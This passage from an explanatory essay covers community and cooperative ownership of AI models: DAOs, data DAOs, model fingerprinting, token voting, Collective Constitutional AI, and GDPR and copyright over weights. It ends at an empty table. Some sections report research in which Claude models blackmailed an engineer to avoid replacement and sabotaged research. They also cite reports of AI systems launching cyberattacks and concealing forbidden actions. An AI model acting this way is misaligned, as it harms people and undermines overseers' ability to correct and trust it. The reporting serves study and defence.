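In *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (2023), Cotton and Tatar argue that the DAO did not really decentralise decisions about Holly+. Herndon and the studio had already settled the model's design, how people could use it and the terms of the stewardship. Token holders governed the approved artworks but not the model's development. Cotton and Tatar used only public information, and treasury votes could have influenced later tools. Even so, Herndon supplied the training recordings, her developers built the model,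 and whoever ran the website could switch it off. The Fader's *Holly Herndon announces new voice instrument and “digital twin” Holly+* (2021) reported that the DAO would hold the tool's intellectual property. That would have strengthened the DAO's legal position, but it would still have needed the developers' help to change or delete anything.

The DAO did approve some works. Herndon said in CoinDesk's *‘How Can Information Be Free but Expensive?’* (March 2022) that the project was auctioning the first submissions to pay for its next season. She told New Suns that she was "really happy with the first experiment", but that time would tell whether a DAO was the best structure for it. In *In Conversation With* (2025), published by the crypto investor Archetype, Dryhurst said that he was less idealistic about DAOs than before and that many had collapsed. In Scientific American's *This musician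 built an AI clone of her voice*, Herndon described Holly+ as something she and Dryhurst did "around 2021" and did not mention the DAO. The DAO seems never to have announced that it was closing, and there is no sign of recent votes.

This uncertainty matters because Herndon had told Zora Zine that the DAO could look after her voice when she was "no longer around", which a group of volunteers can't do if it fades within a few years. For their later choral project, she and Dryhurst relied on a company acting under contracts.

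### Vana and the Reddit model

Vana, a company that began as a class project at MIT, applies the same kind of governance to data from very large numbers of people. In February 2024 Reddit made a $60 million deal that let Google train AI on Reddit users' posts, and the users had no part in the negotiations. *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, a friendly profile by Winn published by MIT, describes Vana's alternative. People download their data from large platforms, which the law generally entitles them to do, and keep it in encrypted digital wallets. Developers propose models, and people who like a proposal pool their data in a "data DAO", which issues tokens. Vana promises these contributors a share of the model in proportion to their contribution, and they are supposed to receive a reward every time somebody uses the model.

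More than 140,000 people contributed Reddit data, including posts, comments and messages, to train a model that generates Reddit posts. According to Winn, they kept ownership of the model and set the terms for its use by others. He does not report what terms they chose, how many voted or what anyone earned. When he wrote his profile, Vana had over a million users and more than 20 live data DAOs. Those figures show that people are willing to contribute data, but not that they control the resulting models or make money from them.

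The model would have to earn a great deal for each contributor's share to matter. If the Reddit model brought in as much as Google paid Reddit, an equal split among 140,000 people would give each of them about $430. If it earned $100,000, they would get 71 cents each. Vana promises to pay contributors according to how much their data helped, but this is hard to measure because removing one contributor out of 140,000 would hardly change the model. Paying by volume would be simpler but would favour the people who post most. If votes were proportional to tokens, those people would also have the most say over the model.

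A contributor's clearest power is to withhold her data from the next developer. Her old posts have already shaped the Reddit model's weights, as have messages sent to her by people who may never have heard of Vana.

Vana also says contributors will receive a reward for every use of a model, which is hard to reconcile with its invitation to developers to propose open-source models. If anybody can download the weights and run them at home, Vana has no obvious way to detect this, let alone charge for it.

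### Sentient's fingerprints

*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) addresses this problem for Sentient, a project whose goal is for communities to own openly available models. The paper calls an AI loyal if the community that built it owns it, shapes its values and controls what it does. Since anyone with a copy of a model can run it without permission, the paper aims to make unlicensed use detectable and expensive.

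Sentient trains secret questions into the model, each with an unusual answer. A question and its answer together make a fingerprint. The scheme then works like this:

1. A host that wants to offer the model to the public signs an agreement and deposits money, known as its stake.
2. The host receives a copy of the weights with fingerprints in it. Before answering a customer, it must send the query to Sentient's platform and get a signed permission, which lets the platform count and charge for each use.
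3. People called provers pose as customers and ask the host's service secret questions.
4. If the service gives the secret answer and the host has no permission for that query, the platform concludes that the host was using the model without reporting it, and takes its stake.

Each secret question works only once, because checking it reveals it to the host, which can then train the model to forget it, so the scheme needs a great many questions. Suppose a dishonest host answers one query in a thousand, chosen at random, without getting permission. The chance of catching it with *n* secret questions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 questions and about 98% for 4,000.

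According to Oh and colleagues, earlier methods could add at most about 100 fingerprints without damaging the model. They report adding tens of thousands by choosing each fingerprint's answer from just outside the model's most probable words. Such an answer is unlikely enough to identify the model, but not so unlikely that learning it harms the model's other abilities. In their tests, about 4,000 of these fingerprints survived further training meant to remove them, compared with fewer than 100 when the answers were random English phrases.

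The penalty works only against a host that has signed the agreement and deposited a stake. If the host leaks its copy, the next person to run it has no stake to lose. A fingerprint might still help the community prove in court where that copy came from, provided the community can find the person and has a legal right to enforce. A prover has to query the model to check for a fingerprint, so fingerprinting can't detect private use, such as a thief running the woman's adapter at home to write letters in her style.

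Oh and colleagues call their current scheme "semi-open" for this reason. They propose a later version in which anyone could download the weights, but the model would run only with a cryptographic signature from its community. This would give the community real power to switch the model off, provided that people running it on their own machines could not bypass the signature requirement.

Much of a "community-owned" model can also come from outside the community, as with Sentient's first model, Dobby. Sentient made it by further training two of Meta's Llama models to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency, even when users try to talk them out of it. The training data came partly from a small campaign to collect supporters' opinions. Sentient plans to collect these opinions automatically and weight them by the stake each owner has committed, so the values counted as the community's would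 mostly be those of its largest investors.

The deposit could also deter hosts from changing the model's behaviour. Oh and colleagues give the example of a host that retrains a free-speech model to refuse all political questions. Provers would identify the model by its fingerprints and show that its values had changed, and the host would lose its deposit. Serpentine has no deposit to take if a developer misuses the choirs' recordings. But a betrayal of a community's values is much easier to dispute than a fingerprint match, so somebody would have to rule on whether the host had committed one.

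### How few holders can carry a vote

Counting votes by tokens, a system that Fortune (2026) likens to shareholder voting, stops people from gaining extra votes by opening many blockchain accounts, as they could if each account had one vote. A cooperative avoids this problem because it knows who its members are.

In a case study of Compound and Uniswap, two DAOs that run financial software, Messias found that an average of 2.84 voters were enough to supply half the votes on a proposal. Voting could also be unfairly expensive for small holders, who may have to pay a transaction fee that is large relative to the value of their tokens.

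Suppose 1,000 people together hold a million tokens in a DAO that controls a singer's voice model. An investor has 150,000 tokens, the founder 90,000 and a developer 60,000. The other 997 people have about 702 each. Somebody proposes licensing the voice for advertisements. All three large holders vote, and so do 199 of the others, about one in five.

| | Votes by tokens | One member, one vote |
|---|---|---|
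| Votes cast | About 439,700 | 202 |
| Votes needed for a majority | About 219,900 | 102 |
| Fewest people who can supply them | 2 | 102 |

The investor and the founder can pass the proposal even if the developer and all 199 small holders oppose it. If the three large holders vote together, the small holders need a turnout of about 43% to defeat them. Even READ-COOP's last two recorded general meetings drew only 29% of its members.

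DAOs often struggle to get people to vote. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) studies a platform that raised $30 million in 66 seconds by promising large-scale collaboration. It hosted 92 DAOs, most of them small and short-lived. In a 60-day trial with a community of about 5,000 members, few people voted and many proposals failed to win a majority. Users interviewed for the study said that voting was costly and complicated, and that token ownership gave some members too much power. By 2023, everyone had stopped using the platform.

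Large holders do not always vote either. *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (2025) found that in Decentraland, a DAO that governs a virtual world, a few members held much of the voting power but made little use of it. The remaining voters may then decide most questions until a large holder decides to vote. Han, Lee and Li (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, warn that large holders' interests may differ from those of ordinary users. In the example above, the investor profits from every licence, while the singer has to hear her own voice advertising things she may dislike.

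The people who run a DAO may also act without a vote. According to The Defiant's *Gnosis treasury redemption vote swings as whale counters cofounder*, an investor in the Gnosis DAO claimed that its treasury manager had received an instruction to reclassify 250,000 tokens without a vote or public announcement. He estimated that this would cut the assets behind each token by about 16.5%. Token holders can at least look for evidence of such a change in blockchain records, but they would find it much harder to notice that an engineer had altered a model's weights on a private server.

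DAOs have lost some of their appeal. Fortune quotes one assessment that the industry spent ten years "rediscovering the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea". Tally, a company that made voting tools for DAOs, shut down after more than five years because it did not yet see a business in them that could support venture investment. These setbacks are stronger evidence against frequent token votes than against collective ownership in general. READ-COOP, for example, leaves daily management to a board and limits how many votes a member can buy.

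### Ooki, Lido and the risk of voting

Token holders may also be personally liable for what their DAO does. Shareholders are normally not liable for their company's debts, but members of a DAO that has not registered as a legal entity may be liable for its debts. Two cases in federal courts in California show how this can happen.

Ooki DAO ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders first ran the software through a company, then passed control to token holders, partly in the hope of escaping regulation. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business. In December the court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued, and that the CFTC had given it proper notice through the help box and forum on its website. Nobody defended the DAO in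 court, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The court ruled against the association and did not decide whether each token holder owed the money. But the CFTC had defined the association as the holders who had voted, which would include someone who voted against an unlawful proposal but not someone who ignored the vote. One of the CFTC's commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, partly because she thought this definition would discourage people from taking part in governance.

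Lido DAO runs a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and earns rewards for helping to operate the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels, a private investor, bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. In November 2024 the court ruled that, if his allegations were true, Lido was a general partnership under California law. It also allowed him to pursue three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as partners, because he had alleged that they took part in running the DAO. The court dismissed his claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because he had not alleged enough involvement.

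General partners are personally liable for all of a partnership's debts, so the Lido ruling is more alarming than the Ooki judgment for large, active token holders. Its implications for somebody who has a few tokens and votes once a year are less clear. The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, and it did not rule that every token holder was a partner. Neither ruling binds courts in other countries, including Germany, where Herndon and Dryhurst were living when they set up Holly+.

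Both cases nevertheless give cautious members a reason not to vote, which would leave decisions to even fewer people. A member of a model DAO could reduce her risk by staying passive, but she would give up the influence her tokens were supposed to provide. READ-COOP's members do not face this choice, because Austrian law limits their losses whether or not they vote.

A DAO can get similar protection by registering as a legal entity. Wyoming, for example, passed a law in 2024 that lets a DAO with a nonprofit purpose and at least 100 members become a legal person separate from those members. A registered DAO could also sign a contract with the company that hosts its model and sue if the company ignored a vote to switch the model off.

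## From a members' vote to a model's behaviour: Collective Constitutional AI

A contract can oblige a host to switch a model off, and members can easily see whether the host has done it. But members may also vote for something less definite, such as making their models more honest or less flattering. Somebody then has to turn those words into training, and it may be hard to tell afterwards how much the model has changed. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried the whole process with the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans helped to write the rules for a chatbot, though none of them owned any part of it.

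### From 1,127 suggestions to a constitution

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. To qualify, people had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. The organisers added this filter because their pilots had attracted a lot of spam. As a result, the sample represents Americans who were already talking about AI, not the general public. The organisers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but someone could have done either without recently reading about generative AI or discussing it.

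Participants used Polis, the voting tool that the choirs also used, to agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's rules for Claude. Participants could add more once they had voted on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

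The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that this kind of training could not meet. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything.

Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one of 708 people and one of 386. (That makes 1,094, more than the reported number of participants.) The organisers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", the probability that a member of one group agrees multiplied by the same probability for the other:

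GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with one statement, while 78% of each group agree with a second statement. The first has slightly more support overall (79%) but a lower score (0.475, compared with 0.61 for the second).

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work on a text of similar length. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to reach it. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, it would be left out if 28% of the smaller group disagreed or passed.

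*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That understates how much support a statement needed, but it fits the position of someone who lost the vote, since she would get the same model as everybody else.

Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, and at least two people checked each merged statement. But participants never voted on the merged statements.

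### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic trained the model with Constitutional AI, a method it had introduced the year before. The model first answers difficult requests, then uses the written principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. It then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices to train a scoring model, then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher.

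The older method relies on people's choices between answers, so a model's values stay implicit in thousands of judgments by hired raters. The public can read and dispute written principles more easily, which is why the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the method based on them a promising starting point for public input.

For comparison, Anthropic trained a second model on its own constitution. It used the same data, requests and random seeds for both models, so any consistent difference between them should come from the constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

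| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess and come from people who compared two models' answers. A gap of 22 points means raters preferred one model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues label the last measure "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their discussion. If the discussion's label is right, the public's model did slightly worse, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

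The clearest improvement was in social bias. On a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. Bias fell by a comparatively large amount for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility, though the experiment cannot show that any one principle caused the change.

The models also differed in which questions they would answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model seems to have declined more often. Its answers also matched those of Americans in opinion surveys less closely than Anthropic's did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. This is not very surprising, because the members of the public who wrote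 its constitution had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their views.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. Their closest test was to show both models principles that only the public had chosen. The public's model tended to agree with these principles and the other did not, but a model can agree with a principle without following it. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well such models follow specific principles.

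The vote also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, because nobody voted on which should prevail. One line of the public's constitution favours the response that "least invades privacy", and the next favours the one that is "as helpful to the user as possible". If the woman with the faulty assistant asks for help with a letter, using her friend's confidences might make the draft more helpful but less private.

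### Influence without ownership

These participants affected a model's weights more than the choirs did, or than the members of the Inference Cooperative have so far. Yet they held none of the five powers. Anthropic chose the rest of the training data, ran the training and kept the weights. The instructions included a promise that participants would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and they did so once. They could not order another round of training if they disliked the result, or demand a copy of the model.

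Members of a cooperative could own a model and still have less influence than this. To have as much, they would need someone to moderate their suggestions, merge them, set a cut-off and train the model, and that person would have a good deal of discretion. But as owners, members can look at the edits, repeat the process next year and replace anyone who did it badly.

### Whether the training carries over

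The models of 2023 answered questions, but an assistant that reads someone's mail and acts on it will meet situations that the voters never imagined. Members therefore need to know whether training on a principle also changes the assistant's behaviour in those situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly with two older Claude models. They gave the models fictional dilemmas in which doing something plainly wrong would serve the model's goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced.

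They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then got an equally good result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations quite unlike the test. A user faced the dilemma, and the AI gave careful advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements survived later training.

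Good scores can also be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

Models have also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, writes that the company increasingly needs such research to anticipate how training will shape its models' behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found their successful methods by testing many datasets. A cooperative that turned every principle its members adopted into a few hundred sample conversations would be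 closer to the first attempt, which barely worked.

They found that, in a test where the AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. This is especially awkward for personal models, because a user may choose her assistant's name or have it write as her. Good behaviour that the developer tied to one character might then weaken.

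Members might instead vote to remove bad examples from the training data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind found that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three faults: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a fictional scenario. Dropping certain requests from the training data did not remove the date confusion or the blackmail, but having a different AI write the answers to those requests did. These two faults had apparently come largely from the AI that wrote the original answers, and a model could pick them up from answers that did not obviously display them. Negative emotion depended less on which AI wrote the answers. A cooperative that trains on AI-written examples should therefore tell its members which AI wrote the examples.

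### What a cooperative could promise, and how it could check

On this evidence, a cooperative should not promise that its models will follow whatever principles the members adopt. It could promise to publish every edit made to the principles between the vote and training, to test the new model before anyone relies on it, and to keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

Some decisions can be carried out without training the model. If members vote that assistants may draft messages but never send them, an engineer can withhold the permission to send. Members can rely on that much more safely than on a promise about how a model will behave, so they should first ask whether ordinary software can do what they want.

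For everything else, the cooperative could copy the best feature of the 2023 experiment and train two versions that differ only in the principle. Members who had no part in the training could write the tests and keep them from the engineers. Some tests should look nothing like the training examples, and some should use the names that members give their assistants.

A model that passes 300 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 50 messages a day would get one wrong every two days on average.

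Common faults may be cheap to reduce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about half an hour on one data-centre chip, or roughly $1.50 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and in longer conversations. Finding the methods took many runs, but a cooperative could reuse them. However, all ten faults already had public benchmarks, and no benchmark measures whether a letter sounds like the woman who signs it.

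Reading a model's answers may also become a weaker check. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Anthropic is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. An outside auditor would need access to the model's weights to do this, which a cooperative could grant only if it had its own copy rather than just buying answers from a supplier.

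### When a member disagrees with the majority

The public's constitution includes an instruction to be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". That is sensible for a chatbot that serves strangers, but it doesn't suit a campaigner who wants help with her speeches. Another principle is to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". The woman with the faulty assistant objected to its sharp letters to her sister, but she might want a sharp one to a landlord who has kept her deposit. If the cooperative trained such principles into weights that all its members shared, she would have to accept them in every draft, persuade the others to change them, or leave.

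The majority may not have a settled view to impose. Suppose a cooperative has three members, Amira, Beth and Carlos, who must choose one rule for how their assistants handle information that other people shared in confidence. The options are "Forget", where the assistant never keeps the information; "Ask", where it keeps the information but asks before using it; and "Use", where it uses the information whenever that would help.

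| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Forget | Ask | Use |
| Beth | Ask | Use | Forget |
| Carlos | Use | Forget | Ask |

Carlos hates interruptions, so he would rather have an assistant that knows nothing than one that keeps asking. The members vote on the options two at a time:

- Forget beats Ask, because Amira and Carlos prefer it.
- Ask beats Use, with the votes of Amira and Beth.
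- Use beats Forget, since Beth and Carlos both rank it higher.

Whichever rule they adopt, two of the three would prefer another. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Whoever sets the agenda has power over the result, because the option that enters last always wins. If the first vote is between Forget and Ask, Forget wins and then loses to Use. If it is between Ask and Use, Ask wins and then loses to Forget.

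Three members can rank three options in 216 possible combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a circle. Real opinions are not random, and circles disappear if everyone places the options along the same line and prefers those nearer their own favourite. Here the line would run from Forget through Ask to Use, but Carlos breaks the pattern by ranking Ask, the middle option, last.

Any voting method that treats these three members alike and the options alike must end in a tie, because each option has one first place, one second and one third. If each member approved of her top two options, every option would get two votes out of three, or 67%. If the members counted as a single opinion group, that would be below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used. The members could draw lots, let an elected chair decide, keep the rule they already have, or ask whether they need a single rule.

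### A shared minimum with personal settings

Personal models make it easy to give each member a different rule, through an adapter or a system prompt. Amira could have Forget, Beth could have Ask and Carlos could have Use. This satisfies all three members, but Carlos's friends, who told him things in confidence, have no vote. Amira might also object if she writes to Carlos.

A compromise is to set a minimum that binds everyone and let members choose freely above it. Suppose the minimum is that no assistant may use something told in confidence without asking. Amira and Beth keep their first choices, but Carlos can no longer choose Use, so he switches to Forget. The table shows how each member ranks the rule their own assistant follows.

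| Arrangement | Amira | Beth | Carlos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget for everyone | First | Third | Second |
| Ask for everyone | Second | First | Third |
| Use for everyone | Third | Second | First |
| Personal settings only | First | First | First |
| Shared minimum, then personal settings | First | First | Second |

Amira and Beth would still have to outvote Carlos to adopt the minimum. A yes-or-no vote cannot produce a cycle, but a choice among three minimums could, with each one losing to another by majority vote. The charter could limit the minimum to matters that affect other people, so that the majority can't put all its preferences into it. The minimum could then cover Carlos's use of his friends' secrets, but usually not the tone of his letters to his landlord.

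A charter could also require broad support for any shared rule, as the 2023 experiment did. That would protect members with unusual tastes, but it would also let a small group block a rule that protects outsiders. An ordinary majority seems better for rules about other people's secrets, and a stricter requirement for rules that restrict only the member herself.

Earlier research cited in *C3AI* found that training on a few general principles made assistants relatively harmless, while specific principles gave better control over the details of their behaviour. General principles may therefore be enough for some of the minimum, but a rule about confidences should specify exactly what the assistant must do. The cooperative should enforce that rule in software where it can. Where it has to rely on training, it would need to test every member's adapter separately, because training a model on one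 person's messages can weaken its existing safeguards.

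## What the law lets people demand of a trained model

A member whose retrained assistant still repeats what a friend told her in confidence can complain to her cooperative, which may fix the problem. If the cooperative refuses, or a company holds the adapter, she needs a right that a regulator or court will enforce. In Europe she would probably start with the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The messages she supplied are clearly personal data. She may also have rights over the adapter, depending on whether its weights count as personal data.

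### When weights count as personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because training reduces text to fragments and the statistical relationships between them. Under that interpretation, people have rights over what went into a model and what comes out, but not over the weights. Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, rejected any such general rule. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and regulators have to decide case by case whether somebody could extract it.

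A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, the risk that someone could extract that person's data directly from the weights or obtain it through a query, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone, including someone who gets the model without permission, is reasonably likely to use. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and people keep rights only over the data.

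Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic her voice. The GDPR therefore covers a clone of a singer's voice, however securely a company stores it. The EDPB does not mention writing assistants, but an adapter made to write like one woman seems similar enough to a voice clone to fall in the same category. If it can repeat her friend's confidences, it also contains the friend's personal data. A shared bank of adapter parts is harder to classify, since it might hold only habits common to many users.

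The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It also says little about how a person would exercise each right against a model's weights, so lawyers have to work that out from the wording of the rights.

### Access, portability, objection and erasure

The right of access entitles the woman to a copy of her personal data and an account of how the company uses it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the copy must be faithful and intelligible. A chat history meets that standard, but the 17 million unlabelled numbers in a 34 MB adapter do not. The company could reasonably answer her request with the training messages and an explanation of how it used them. She might reply that a voice clone becomes intelligible once somebody runs it, but the company could then argue that a copy would expose its trade secrets.

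The right to portability covers less, letting her take data away in a machine-readable format or have the company send it straight to a competitor. It applies only to data she "provided", and only where the company relies on her consent or a contract with her. Regulators treat data that a service records as she uses it, such as her listening history, as provided, but not what the company derives from that data. An adapter is derived data, so she can take her ten years of messages to a competitor and train a new adapter there, but she cannot demand the old one.

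A person can object when a company uses her data on the legal ground of "legitimate interests", which does not require her consent. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it. Objecting before training keeps her data out of the weights. Objecting later may stop the company from running a model that contains her data, but does not undo the training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests that developers let people opt out without giving reasons, and wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object. It lists both as extra safeguards, so developers need not always adopt them.

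The right to erasure applies if, for example, she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for processing her data, or if it never had a legal ground. Where the weights contain her data, erasure should extend to them. The EDPB confirms that a regulator can order a company to delete a whole model built on unlawfully processed data, but only if that is proportionate, and retraining the model may be enough. Deleting an adapter is easy to justify because, on the earlier estimate, the computing to replace it costs about $13. A company that would lose a $13 million base model has a much better argument that deletion is disproportionate.

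The woman's friend also has rights of access, objection and erasure under the GDPR, even though a trustee would owe the friend no loyalty. But the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so the friend could not use it against the woman if she ran the adapter on her own laptop for her own letters. A cooperative that hosted the adapter would still have to answer the friend's request.

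Hosting also makes a cooperative responsible for checking models it did not build. If a model contains personal data, the EDPB expects whoever deploys it to assess whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. A cooperative should therefore look into how an open-weight base model's developer obtained its training data before members depend on the model.

A company could comply with all of these requests and still run an assistant that writes sharply to the woman's sister, because the rights cover data, not a model's tone.

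### Whether a model contains copies of works

A similar question about what weights contain comes up in copyright law. Courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. During the trial, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the model's training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the finished model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge held that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). The judge found that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from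 Stability AI v Getty*).

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts and received them, either exactly or with slight changes. The court compared these answers with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). GEMA did not need to see the training data to prove this. The court also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the copies that training left in the model.

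Getty argued from how Stability AI had made its model, and GEMA from what the defendant's model produced, so the two rulings conflict less than they seem to. But in July 2026 the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno on similar grounds, and compared its model to an MP3, which also stores music imperfectly. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

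Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court mistook incidental memorisation for copying. That objection is weaker for a personal model, because a developer may train an adapter repeatedly on one person's small collection of texts, which makes memorisation more likely, and may want the adapter to reproduce her favourite phrases.

Both rulings are under appeal. OpenAI's case is before Munich's higher court, and Getty was due to argue its appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). That month the EU's Court of Justice also received advice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.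 If the judges agree, they may not decide the status of trained models in this case.

If the Munich reasoning survives, the woman's friend could use it when the adapter reproduces a letter the friend wrote, provided the letter is original enough for copyright. But the woman herself has probably licensed her messages to the company in its terms of service. The reasoning helps a singer less, because copyright protects songs and recordings but not the sound of a voice. A clone that sang only new songs and never reproduced her recordings could escape a copyright claim.

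GEMA won damages, information about OpenAI's revenue from the lyrics, and an order that OpenAI stop reproducing them in the model or its answers. Each breach could cost OpenAI up to €250,000. The order requires OpenAI to remove nine songs from a trained model, which is technically difficult. It does not give GEMA a say over the model's behaviour or a copy of its weights.

### Why deleting the data does not make a model forget

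Training goes through examples and adjusts the weights a little each time. In its simplest form, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(xₜ, θₜ)

θₜ is the weights before the step, xₜ is the example, L is the model's error on that example, and η is the size of the adjustment. ∇ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the step moves the weights the other way. If one example is a letter from the friend, every later step starts from weights that her letter has already changed, so an engineer cannot just find its contribution and subtract it. If the company deletes the letter from its files, the model will give the same answers as before.

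Retraining without the letter is the reliable remedy. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that reduces the computation this takes. It divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Private adapters extend this idea by giving each person a separate part. A cooperative that has kept a member's training examples can drop the friend's letters and train a new adapter for a few dollars. A shared bank of adapter parts saves storage but loses this advantage.

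Other methods try to make a finished model forget. An engineer might train it to do badly on the unwanted text, or to give a harmless answer instead. These methods often suppress information without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on those other facts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that some unlearned models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after compression to four bits per weight. People often compress models this way to run them at home.

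*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer approach, which trains a partly scrambled copy of the suppressed model to imitate its answers. The copy has little chance to learn what the suppressed model no longer reveals. In the paper's tests, the results came close to those of retraining from scratch and took 60% to 80% of the computing. That could save a great deal on a base model, but retraining is simpler for an adapter.

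Suppression may be enough when a company keeps the weights and only lets people ask the model questions. It is much less safe if a cooperative gives members copies of their adapters.

### American orders to destroy models

A regulator can avoid the problem of unlearning by ordering the whole model destroyed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has done this several times since 2019.

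| Company | Year announced | What triggered the order | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
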